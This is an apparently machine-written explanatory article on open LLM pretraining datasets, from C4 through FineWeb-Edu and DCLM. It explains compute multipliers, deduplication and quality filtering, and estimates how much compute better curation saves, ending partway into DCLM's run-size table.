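# Open pretraining datasets from C4 to Atlantic-CC as a measure of returns to data-curation research

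## What is a pretraining dataset, and how can a better one be worth extra compute?

A pretraining dataset is the text a large language model learns from during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. In that stage, the model is trained only to predict what comes next in a text. Later stages, which teach it to follow instructions or reason at length, build on what it learned there. Since 2019, companies, universities and nonprofit groups have released a series of these datasets for anyone to download, starting with Google's C4 and continuing with The Pile, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, DCLM, Nemotron-CC and Atlantic-CC. Most of them draw on the same archive of web pages and differ mainly in curation, which includes everything done to turn the raw pages into training text. Good curation lets a model reach a given level of ability with less computation, so researchers can measure a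 dataset's value by how much computation it saves.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. A model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

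Researchers count the cost of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and Kaplan and colleagues supplied a rule that makes the count easy. To predict one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, another 4. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is then

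C ≈ 6ND.

*Hubs or Fringes* (2026), a study of how to select web pages, used one of the fixed training set-ups that the DCLM project publishes for comparing datasets. This set-up has 412 million parameters and about 8.2 billion tokens, so training takes 6 × (4.12 × 10⁸) × (8.2 × 10⁹), or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Commercial runs are far larger. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its Beam model uses 23.4 billion parameters for any one token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 165,000 times as much. Many of the experiments that compare datasets are at the small end of this range.

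The rule is an approximation, and people apply it differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them. These parameters can make up a large share of a small model, so two compute figures are comparable only if both count parameters the same way.

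### From web crawl to training text

Most open datasets draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and its whole collection exceeds 10 petabytes. Much of that collection is repetition. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

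Curation starts with extraction, which pulls the readable text out of each page's code and drops menus and advertisements. A poor extractor also loses equations and program code. Language identification then sorts the documents by language. Deduplication removes documents or passages that exactly or nearly repeat others. Heuristic filters use simple rules to discard pages, such as those that are very short or have an implausible average word length. A quality classifier, which is a small trained model, scores the remaining documents, and only those above some threshold stay. Mixing sets the proportions of web text, code, scientific papers and other sources, and how often the best material repeats. Several recent datasets add rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites web documents into new training text. Careful teams also search for and remove test questions that have leaked into the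 data. The order varies, and many teams run the heuristic filters before they deduplicate.

Reflection AI discarded most of the text it collected. The company began with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other providers, and 97 billion documents remained after exact deduplication. The English documents held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion, heuristic filters left 19.5 trillion, and classifiers left 9.7 trillion, about 9% of the English total. In training on the final mixture, the model made about one and a half passes through the English web text and more than two through the code.

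### The compute multiplier

Suppose a team trains models at several compute budgets on an old dataset and plots their benchmark scores against compute. The points lie on a rising curve. The team repeats the exercise with a new dataset and gets a second curve, above the first. The vertical gap between them is a number of benchmark points. The horizontal gap is the compute multiplier: the compute needed to reach some score p on the old dataset, divided by the compute needed to reach it on the new one,

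M(p) = C_old(p) / C_new(p).

If models reach a score of, say, 50% at 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old dataset and at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the new one, the multiplier is 10¹⁹ / (2.5 × 10¹⁸) = 4, meaning that models trained on the old dataset need four times as much compute to reach the same score.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a 2x compute multiplier as an innovation that lets a developer get the same coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million. The research group Epoch AI describes the same leftward shift of the curve, and calls actual compute times the multiplier "effective compute".

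Benchmark points alone would be a poor measure of improvement, because a point on one test has no fixed relation to a point on another. For this reason, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used training compute as a common unit and called the measure "compute-equivalent gain". *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The models averaged 53.2 on ten tasks with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Whether the 3.1-point gain over DCLM is small or large depends on how much more compute a model trained on DCLM would need to match it.

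Davidson and colleagues instead start from the score that an improvement achieves with a given amount of compute, then estimate how much compute would be needed to reach that score without it. In the example, this method estimates how much compute the old dataset would need to match the new one's result at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale of compute, the answer is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the multiplier is again 4. If the curves are not parallel, the two methods disagree. The second method may also require extrapolating the old curve beyond the largest training run on the old dataset.

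When researchers measure performance by loss on a fixed test text, they can replace the graph with a formula. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and it falls with compute along a curve close to

L(C) = aC^(−β) + c,

where c is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. If a new dataset lowers a to a′ and leaves β and c alone, setting the two losses equal gives M = (a/a′)^(1/β). Compute has dropped out of the expression, so the multiplier is the same for a small run and a huge one. It is also very sensitive, because β is small. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted (their version had no floor), a loss 5% lower is worth 2.8 times the compute, and an error of 1% in the loss moves the multiplier by more than a fifth. Reflection AI, which screens its own changes with a formula of this kind, treats anything below a 5% gain in compute efficiency as noise.

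If a dataset alters β, its multiplier changes with the size of the run. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) recommends that researchers always report whether an improvement is to the constant, which saves the same factor at every scale, or to the exponent, which saves a larger factor as runs grow. The effect of curation may depend on scale. When Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty tiers of quality, keeping only the top three worked best in its smallest runs, and keeping the top six worked best in its largest. A filter that works best in a small experiment may be too strict for a large model that needs more text.

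### Why loss on changing data misleads

Loss is the natural measure for comparing models when the data stay the same. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits. The average loss depends on how predictable the text is as well as on the model. A dataset full of cookie notices would produce a very low loss because a model soon learns to predict them. Removing the notices would raise the average loss on the text that remains, although the model trained on that text would probably be more useful. Comparing each model's loss on its own dataset would therefore favor worse curation.

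Testing both models on one shared text removes that fault, but the result depends a good deal on which text is chosen. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) tracked two models, one trained on web text and one on a mixture with scientific material. Their losses were close on FineWeb-Edu, which was part of the web model's training data, but much further apart on every other text. The gap on those texts was often wider than the whole fall in loss during training. A multiplier calculated from one of these texts would have had little relation to one calculated from another.

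Loss on training-like text can mislead even within a single project. In its report on the Alice AI model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex compared how its tuning runs ranked by loss with how they ranked by benchmark score. Agreement was only 42% when loss was measured on held-out documents from the training corpus, compared with 87% on selected web pages, 93% on benchmark text and 94% on selected code. Yandex had picked the code partly because it tracked programming benchmarks, which explains some of the 94% agreement, but the gap from 42% is too large for this to explain all of it.

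Comparing models on a common test text also requires a unit that does not depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Bits per byte, the total loss in bits over the whole text divided by the text's length in bytes, is such a unit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports using it. Across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of data, every run fell on a single curve relating bits per byte to downstream ability. But those runs compared methods of expanding data, which is a less demanding test than comparing C4 with a dataset full of textbook-like pages.

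The alternative is to use benchmarks. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this to compare one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. It scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy English question-answering tests, mostly multiple-choice. Within each dataset, it still used loss on held-out text from that dataset to pick the best model size for the budget, which is legitimate because the data do not change in that comparison. However, benchmark scores are noisy in small models, and these ten tests favor datasets with a lot of similar text.

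### Saving tokens and saving compute

Papers on data often report that a method needs fewer tokens. If the model's size is fixed, compute falls by the same factor, because N is constant in C = 6ND. For example, if the 412-million-parameter model reaches its old score after 2.05 billion tokens instead of 8.2 billion, tokens and compute both fall by a factor of four.

The savings in compute and tokens differ once the size of the model can change. For any compute budget, the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow at the same rate, which means each grows as the square root of compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts the study's demonstration, in which a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on four times as much text, outperformed one with 280 billion at equal compute. DCLM's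 set-ups use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, spending 10¹⁹ FLOP on the old dataset in the earlier example means training a model with 289 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. With the new dataset, the model has 144 million parameters and trains on 2.9 billion tokens, which takes a quarter of the compute but half the tokens.

Some methods also increase the compute needed to train on each token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model change that increases it by about 25%. After accounting for that increase, the compute saving at a fixed model size is 1.10 times, which implies a token saving of nearly 1.4 times. A method can also save tokens without saving compute. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) reduced the amount of scarce specialist text needed by a factor of up to 1.87 by mixing general web text into the later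 stage of training. They held the total number of training steps constant, so the compute stayed the same.

Switching to a better dataset doesn't change the compute needed per training token, so the multiplier is a fair measure of the compute saved during the training run. However, C = 6ND excludes the compute used to prepare the dataset, such as scoring billions of pages with a classifier or rewriting them with a language model. That preparation is most worthwhile when many later runs use the resulting dataset.

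### What a public series of datasets makes possible

Most estimates of progress in AI software come from comparing finished models. The models differ in data, design and size all at once, and developers often do not disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI found that the error bars on such estimates for pretraining ran from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year.

With public datasets, anyone can instead run an experiment, training the same model on a dataset from 2019 and on one from 2025 and attributing the difference to the data. DCLM's set-ups fix the architecture, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of tokens, so only the text varies. DataDecide is a collection of models trained in the same sizes on each of 25 datasets and variants, including C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. *Universal scaling law* (2026) analyzes ten of those sizes, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

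The same experiment can be run with the data fixed and the model recipe changed, meaning the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the initial settings and the training schedule. Yandex did something close to this in-house, training four models on 2 trillion tokens each and keeping every change in the models that followed. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with new data, to 68.6 with a new architecture and to 69.1 with new hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). These gains are in benchmark points and come from one company's upgrade, and outsiders cannot train on its data mixtures. Patel and Han used open datasets and open recipes, so they could train all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets.

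We can use this public record to study how much compute the successive datasets saved, and whether the savings hold on other tests and in larger runs. We can also compare those savings with the gains from better model recipes over the same years, both in total and relative to the research effort each took.

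## What did C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb and FineWeb each change?

Comparisons of open datasets often start from OpenWebText, which Gokaslan and Cohen released in 2019. It is a public imitation of WebText, the unreleased dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which was made of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Using these existing votes as a quality filter kept the dataset small. OpenWebText holds only about 9 billion tokens, according to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which uses it as the 2019 baseline. The four datasets that followed are much larger. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb rely on hand-written rules to clean web pages, while The Pile relies mainly on a careful choice of sources.

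### C4: rules for cleaning a crawl

Google released C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in October 2019 as part of a large comparison of training methods, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019). Common Crawl publishes each crawl as both raw page code and plain text. Raffel and colleagues started with the plain text of the April 2019 crawl, which was mostly menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. They kept only lines that had at least three words, ended in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, and did not mention Javascript. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or that contained a word from a public list of obscenities, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket. When a three-sentence passage occurred more than once, they kept one copy.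 They also kept only pages that a language detector scored as at least 99% likely to be in English. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

The rules are crude, but it is easy to see why they work. Menu items and buttons rarely end in a period, so the punctuation rule removes them without any analysis of the page's layout. Curly brackets are common in program code and rare in prose. (This also means that C4 contains very little code.)

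To test the rules, Raffel and colleagues trained two 220-million-parameter models on 34 billion tokens each, one on C4 and the other on the same crawl with only the language detector applied. These models, called T5, learned to restore hidden words instead of predicting the next word. The researchers then trained each model further on the test tasks, which included GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In a separate experiment, they trained the C4 model with four times as much compute.

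| Training | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 81.46 | 78.78 | 68.04 |
| C4 | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 |
| C4, 4× the steps | 85.33 | 82.45 | 74.72 |
| C4, 2× the steps and 2× the model size | 86.18 | 84.18 | 77.18 |
| C4, 4× the model size | 85.91 | 83.86 | 78.04 |

Ten repeats of the C4 run had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points on these tests, so the effect of filtering is much larger than the variation between runs. The paper gives no compute multiplier, but its table can be used to make a rough estimate. Filtering added 1.82 points on GLUE, and quadrupling the compute added another 2.05 to 2.90. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, filtering was worth between 4^(1.82/2.90) and 4^(1.82/2.05), or 2.4 to 3.4 times the compute. The same calculation gives 2.0 to 3.9 on SuperGLUE and 2.4 to 6.4 on SQuAD, where the highest figure assumes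 that all the extra compute goes into more steps. Overall, filtering was worth roughly 2 to 4 times the compute. These figures may be somewhat too high, because returns to compute usually diminish and the points just below C4's score therefore probably took less compute to gain than the points above it.

A model pretrained on Wikipedia and books scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE, nearly two points higher than one pretrained on C4. Almost all of that lead came from a single reading test that, like the books, draws heavily on fiction. The first model got 51% of the answers on that test exactly right, compared with 26% for the second.

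Raffel and colleagues also tried selecting pages by Reddit votes, as OpenWebText does, and the resulting text was as good as C4 or better on most tasks. But the method yielded only 2 gigabytes from C4 and 17 gigabytes from twelve months of crawls. Rules have the advantage of working on any number of pages, including the great majority that nobody has voted on.

### The Pile: choosing sources

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), from the research group EleutherAI, combined 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, on the theory that more varied text would produce a more broadly capable model. Web pages from Common Crawl make up only 18% of the training mixture. Biomedical papers account for 14%, books 12%, an enlarged version of OpenWebText 10%, arXiv papers 9% and program code from GitHub 8%. The rest includes court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs, mathematics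 problems and emails from the bankrupt company Enron. One pass through the dataset includes the Common Crawl pages once, most of the academic sources twice and Wikipedia three times.

Most of the work went into converting these sources to clean text, but Gao and colleagues also processed web pages differently from C4. They extracted the text from the raw HTML because they found Common Crawl's plain text to be worse. They also used a small classifier to discard pages that did not resemble WebText, so The Pile's filtering was not purely rule-based.

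The Pile paper's main experiment compared three models with 1.3 billion parameters each. One was trained on The Pile, one on unfiltered English web pages and one on CC-100, a set of web pages chosen for their resemblance to Wikipedia. The researchers cut each dataset to about 40 gigabytes, or roughly 12 billion tokens at The Pile's average bytes per token, and removed passages that overlapped with the tests. On held-out text from The Pile, the Pile model scored 0.94 bits per byte, the unfiltered-web model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33 (lower is better). The gap was widest on specialized material such as GitHub code, where the Pile model scored 0.56 and the CC-100 model 1.65.

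This is weak evidence that The Pile is a better dataset in general, because the test text came from the same 22 sources as the Pile model's training text. Results on two outside tests were mixed. The Pile model was clearly better at predicting Wikipedia articles, though its training mixture gave Wikipedia extra weight. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, it scored 50.1%, barely above the 49.7% for CC-100, which is filtered web text. Unfiltered pages scored 43.8%. Gao and colleagues trained at only one compute level, so their results cannot be converted into a compute multiplier.

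In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on the filtered CC-100 dataset predicted The Pile's text worse than the model trained on unfiltered pages did. They suspected that selecting for resemblance to Wikipedia had removed too much of the web's variety.

### RefinedWeb: web text alone

By 2023, many developers believed that a good model needed curated sources such as books and papers alongside web text. But these sources are limited, and under the Chinchilla rule a model the size of GPT-3 already needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times the size of the largest public English datasets. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which was building the Falcon models, tested whether better cleaning could make web text sufficient. Its RefinedWeb dataset contained 5 trillion tokens from every Common Crawl release up to early 2023, and the institute made 600 billion of them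 public (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*).

The RefinedWeb pipeline starts by filtering web addresses. It blocks 4.6 million domains, mostly pornographic, and scores other addresses by the words in them. The team preferred this to C4's list of forbidden words, which also removes medical and legal pages. The pipeline then extracts the main text from each page's HTML with the open-source tool trafilatura and keeps pages that a language classifier labels as English. Rules taken from DeepMind's MassiveWeb dataset remove pages with too much internal repetition, implausible lengths or too many symbols. Further rules delete single lines such as "3 likes" or "sign in", and discard the page if these lines contain more than 5% of its words. Filtering and deduplication together remove nearly 90% of the original documents. The team also blocked Wikipedia,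 arXiv, GitHub and the other main sources of The Pile, so that these could not account for RefinedWeb's results.

The method used to extract text from web pages affects model performance a good deal. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, applied RefinedWeb's rules to the same pages after three kinds of extraction. Models trained on text extracted with Trafilatura or a faster tool scored at least 2.5 points higher than those trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text, on a 22-task average where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Better extraction removes more menus and advertisements, so less of a model's training goes to learning to predict them.

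Deduplication was the most ambitious step. To find near-copies, the team used a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens, turns every sequence into an effectively random number and keeps the smallest number. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity s, the share of their distinct sequences that they have in common. The method repeats this with thousands of different number-generating functions and sorts the results into r groups of b numbers. Two documents count as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one group match, which happens with probability

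P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

With RefinedWeb's 450 groups of 20, MinHash catches 76% of pairs that are 75% similar and 99.4% of pairs that are 80% similar. A second step, exact deduplication, removes any run of about 50 or more tokens that also appears elsewhere, such as a standard legal notice. In small tests with 1-billion-parameter models, the average score on three benchmarks was 43.5 without deduplication, 46.6 with MinHash, 47.2 with exact deduplication and 47.1 with both. Adding MinHash to exact deduplication didn't improve the score, but MinHash is easier to run on trillions of tokens, so the team used it first to reduce the amount of data.

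For the main comparison, Penedo and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, changing only the dataset at each size. The scores below are averages over six common-sense and question-answering tasks.

| Training data | 1B model | 3B model | Compute needed to match RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, before rules and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% | 3.4–4.1× |
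| RefinedWeb, before deduplication | 54.3% | 58.2% | 2.2–2.5× |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% | 2.8–3.3× |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% | 1.2–1.3× |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% | 1× |

The last column is calculated from the paper's scores, not reported in the paper. For example, the raw text scored 52.7% in the small run and 57.4% in the large one, and RefinedWeb's 56.2% lies about 74% of the way between them. The large run used 5.1 to 6.7 times as much compute, depending on how the small model's size was rounded. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, training on the raw text would take 3.4 to 4.1 times the small run's compute to reach 56.2% (5.1^0.74 to 6.7^0.74). Each entry comes from a single run, so a lead as small as RefinedWeb's over C4 could be noise.

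RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile is more secure, and it conflicts with The Pile's own evidence. In the deduplication tests, a model trained on The Pile predicted The Pile's text much better than one trained on RefinedWeb, at 0.88 against 1.05 bits per byte, but it scored lower on the three benchmarks, at 43.7 against 47.1. Choosing between the datasets by loss on The Pile's text would therefore have meant choosing the one that does worse on these benchmarks.

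The team also trained models of 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. These matched GPT-3 models of similar size, which were trained partly on curated sources, but only in the team's own test set-up. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3 were higher. Li and colleagues later ran a stronger check with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 138 billion tokens. The model trained on RefinedWeb did better than those trained on C4, RedPajama and Dolma. RedPajama and Dolma include curated sources such as Wikipedia, but like C4 they used Common Crawl's poorer plain text, which may explain part of the result.

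So good web text can match a curated mixture on tests of this kind, though curated text may still be useful. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the Falcon developers still used some in their final models, whose data was 84% web text and 16% curated sources.

### Why removing text saves compute

The simplest explanation for these savings is that the model no longer trains on useless text. If a fraction f of the training text teaches a model nothing, a model of the same size needs 1/(1 − f) times as many tokens to learn as much, so removing that text gives a compute multiplier of 1/(1 − f). RefinedWeb's rules removed 50.8% of the raw tokens, which would imply a multiplier of 2.0 if it was all useless, and interpolating the scores gives 1.7 to 1.9. Rules and deduplication together removed 75.4%, which would imply 4.1, and the scores give 3.4 to 4.1. Because the estimates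 are close, most of the removed text seems to have been nearly useless to the model.

The same calculation shows when a pipeline removes too much. C4's rules discarded 88% of the unfiltered text by size. If all of it had been useless, the multiplier would have been about 8, rather than 2 to 4. Penedo and colleagues removed 66% of The Pile with their own pipeline, which would give a multiplier of 2.9 if all of that text had been useless. The average score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, only about as much as it would from doubling the compute. In both cases, some of the discarded text was probably useful.

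Duplicated text can make a model worse. Raffel and colleagues tested repetition by training models on small pieces of C4 many times over, always for 34 billion tokens in total. Repeating the text 64 times barely affected GLUE scores, but repeating it 1,024 times lowered them by 3.7 points, and 4,096 times by 6.9. Training loss kept falling, which suggests that the models were memorizing the text. The harm may also grow with model size. Penedo and colleagues cite research by Hernandez and others in which a hundred copies of a text harmed a model with 1 billion parameters, while even a few copies could matter for one with 175 billion. If so, deduplication saves a larger share of compute in large runs than small experiments indicate.

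### FineWeb: testing each filter

The designers of the earlier datasets chose most of their rules by looking at pages and using judgment. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, instead tested each step by training models on the result. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, released 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, together with the code and the test models. (Guilherme Penedo is the first author of both this paper and RefinedWeb's.)

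Every test used the same 1.71-billion-parameter architecture. The team trained on 28 billion tokens to compare filters and on 350 billion to study deduplication, or about 2.9 × 10²⁰ and 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per model by C = 6ND. For each version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples and averaged the scores. They chose eight benchmarks on which small models score above chance, improve steadily during training and vary little between runs. In total, they trained more than 70 models.

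FineWeb's first processing steps confirmed RefinedWeb's choices. Models trained on text extracted with Trafilatura performed better than models trained on Common Crawl's plain text, and basic filters for web address, language and quality improved them further. About 36 trillion tokens remained after this filtering.

The team then used MinHash to deduplicate across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and removing from each older one anything that had already appeared in a newer one. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. Surprisingly, a model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens was hardly better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

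To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text performed better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept text. This is probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so a 2013 page with no later copy is more likely to be junk. Deduplicating from newest to oldest leaves mostly pages with no later copy in the old snapshots.

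The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page could still appear once in every snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's performance. They also tried gentler ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each repeated line, but all of them made the models worse. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, while removing the last few dozen copies of an ordinary page can do harm.

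This doesn't show that removing copies across snapshots is always a mistake. RefinedWeb's pipeline also removed pages that reappeared in later crawls, and its models did well. FineWeb's 350-billion-token tests also provide little evidence about how the remaining copies would affect a run that used most of the dataset. In FineWeb's simulation of 100 identical snapshots, totaling 20 trillion tokens, a random sample of 1 billion tokens would contain almost no repeats, and each page would appear fewer than two times on average in a sample of 350 billion. Training on all 20 trillion tokens would include every page 100 times.

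The team next returned to C4, which still did better than their data on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. They applied C4's rules to the crawl C4 was built from. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules together removed only about 7% and worked better than the punctuation rule alone, so the team adopted only those.

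The failed deduplication experiment had left the FineWeb team with a good and a bad version of the same 2013 snapshot, which they compared on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length. Where the distributions differed, they set a threshold that would mostly remove text typical of the bad version. They trained models to test each of the 16 resulting filters and kept three for FineWeb. These remove documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. All the candidate filters scored between 42.0 and 42.9, so the exact choice of three probably mattered less than the systematic method used to find them.

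In the final comparison, on 350 billion tokens from each dataset, FineWeb beat RefinedWeb, C4, The Pile and the other public web datasets. Only FineWeb-Edu, a subset selected with a trained classifier, did better. The paper plots these results as curves and states no compute multiplier for the base dataset. The gain over RefinedWeb is probably modest, since the data had only matched RefinedWeb before the last two sets of filters were applied. If the 22% of the data that the new filters removed had been entirely useless, removing it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

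An equal-token comparison also leaves out FineWeb's size, which is its clearest advantage. At 20 tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb's public 600 billion tokens are enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model without repetition, and FineWeb's 15 trillion are enough for a 750-billion-parameter model. FineWeb has kept growing with new crawls, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) puts it at 18.5 trillion tokens.

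## What did filtering by trained classifiers add, from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM onward?

Hand-written rules remove pages made of menus, fragments or repeated lines, but they keep both a clear explanation of photosynthesis and a tidy page of celebrity gossip. In June 2024, Hugging Face and the DCLM project each released a dataset they had filtered with trained classifiers to separate such pages. Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, and the DCLM project selected DCLM-Baseline from its own, much larger extraction of Common Crawl. OpenAI had already used a classifier on GPT-3's web text, and Gao and colleagues had used one on The Pile's. The 2024 projects tried new kinds of training examples for their classifiers, and both trained language models on the filtered data to measure how much the filtering helped.

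### Building a quality classifier

*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer starts with a huge pool of web pages and a small set of documents that represent good text. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar numbers. The developer then trains a simple classifier on equal numbers of good documents and random web pages to give any document a score between 0 and 1. The developer scores every page in the pool and keeps the top fraction, such as 10%.

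An ideal classifier of this kind would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding x in the good set and in the pool. A page four times as likely to occur in the good set scores 0.8. Because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, a page can score well by being unusual for the web as well as by being typical of the good set.

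The classifier must use little compute per token because it has to process trillions of them. Many projects use fastText, an open-source tool that assigns a vector to every word and short word sequence, averages a document's vectors and computes a score from the average. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. A classifier built on a larger neural network takes about 6,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center chips.

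### FineWeb-Edu: grades from a large model

Penedo and colleagues created the training examples by having Llama 3 70B, an open large language model from Meta, grade the educational value of 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5, adding points one criterion at a time. They stressed grade-school and middle-school knowledge in the instructions because the model might otherwise have favored highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

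Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so the team trained a small model to predict the grades. It consists of an existing embedding model with 110 million parameters, left unchanged, and a linear formula fitted to 410,000 of the graded pages. On the remaining 50,000, the model achieved an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages graded 3 or higher. (F1 combines the share of the model's selections that are correct with the share of qualifying pages it finds.) The team then ran the model on all 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher, which contain 1.3 trillion tokens.

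Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb by training their usual 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, it rose from 46% to 57%.

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the one trained on Matrix, the next-best public dataset, needed 300 billion. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) converts this into an efficiency multiplier of about 7.9. But Matrix differs from FineWeb-Edu in much more than its filter. The comparison with plain FineWeb isolates the classifier better and suggests an even larger saving in tokens, since the FineWeb model had reached only about 33% after 350 billion tokens, nine times as many.

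But MMLU is close to a best case for this filter. Its questions cover the kind of material the graders looked for, and guessing alone scores 25%, so a few points greatly change how far along the curve a model appears to be. FineWeb-Edu raised the average over all eight of the team's benchmarks by only about 2%. Wang and colleagues compared the two datasets with 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu gained 10.8 points on the easier ARC questions and 9.4 on the harder ones, but lost 2.8 on a common-sense test, 1.2 on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 0.7 on HellaSwag. The filtered data's multiplier is below 1 on any test where it does worse at equal compute.

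These losses fit what the classifier removes. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu had proportionally more text about education, history and politics, and less about business, entertainment, travel and real estate. They chose the cutoff of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on tests such as HellaSwag.

### DCLM: one pool and one training recipe

Li and colleagues set up DCLM as a competition. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from all Common Crawl releases before 2023, then fixed the training code and settings for five run sizes. An entrant picks a size, receives a random portion of the pool, selects training text from it, trains a model and tests it on 53 tasks. A separate track allows text from outside the pool. The main measure is the rescaled average on 22 core tasks, which give stable results even for small models.

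| Model parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
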